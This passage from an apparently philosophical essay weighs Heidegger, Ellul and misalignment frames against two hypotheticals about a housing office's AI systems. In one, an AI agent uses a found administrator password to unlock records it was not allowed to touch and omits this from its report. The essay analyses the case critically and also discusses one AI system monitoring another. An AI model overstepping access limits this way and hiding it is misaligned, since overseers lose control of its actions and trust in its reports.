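Such tests would not show what happens to the caseworkers. Suppose they used to get 500 of 10,000 cases a year wrong, and the system gets 200 wrong. If the caseworkers catch 60 per cent of its mistakes, 80 applicants a year suffer a wrong decision. After some years without deciding cases themselves, they may catch only 20 per cent, and the number doubles to 160 although the system hasn't changed. That is still far fewer than 500, so an opponent of the system can't object on grounds of accuracy and has to argue that people are losing something else, such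 as the ability to understand a refusal and contest it.

### An agent that breaks a rule

Suppose the office asks an AI agent to merge two databases by Friday. Some records are locked, and only a manager, who is away, may unlock them. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, unlocks the records, finishes on time and doesn't mention the password in its report.

| Frame | What stands out | What would count against it | What to do |
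|---|---|---|---|
| Enframing | The agent uses the records and the password as so much available material | Nothing in this case | Ask whether anyone should give such work to a machine |
| Technique | The office wanted speed and gave the agent wide access to get it | Agents break rules just as often when nobody sets a deadline | Relax the deadline; change what managers reward |
| Misalignment | Training rewarded finished tasks, and the agent hid how it finished this one | Agents stop once someone states the rule clearly, and report their own breaches | Restrict access, log actions, change the training, and delay using the agent until it passes tests |

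The misalignment frame is clearly the most useful here. Someone who uses it can tell a misunderstood instruction from an unwanted aim, and knows what to do next. Enframing applies equally well to an agent that waits for the manager and one that steals the password. Ihde made the same complaint about Heidegger's analysis of other technologies.

Ellul's idea of technique is of some use here, because human employees under pressure share passwords too. But a strict follower of Ellul would see access controls as more technique, and might discourage the office from using a remedy that works.

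### What the borrowing is worth

The two cases can overlap. After the password incident, the office starts to log everything its agents do. The log is too long to read, so the office buys a second AI system to monitor the first. The staff trust the monitor, and after a few years nobody can say whether it is right. Someone who thinks only about misalignment may call this a success as long as the monitor is reliable, but a reader of Ellul will see that the office has solved one technical problem with another and handed over one more judgement. This insight is the best reason to borrow from Ellul, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that technique is autonomous. Writers can also borrow Thomson's warning about self-understanding without believing in a destiny sent by being.

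The losses come from borrowing the larger claims. Writers who rely on Heidegger's authority have to answer for his politics and his indifference to extinction, and those who rely on Spengler take on his theory of ageing cultures. The claim that technology is already out of control is a bigger problem, because it describes the housing office's system and a takeover by machines in the same words. Control comes in degrees, and the city council in this example still has a good deal of it, since it can order the office to switch the system off. If its members believe they lost control long ago, they have less reason to make sure the system can still be switched off.
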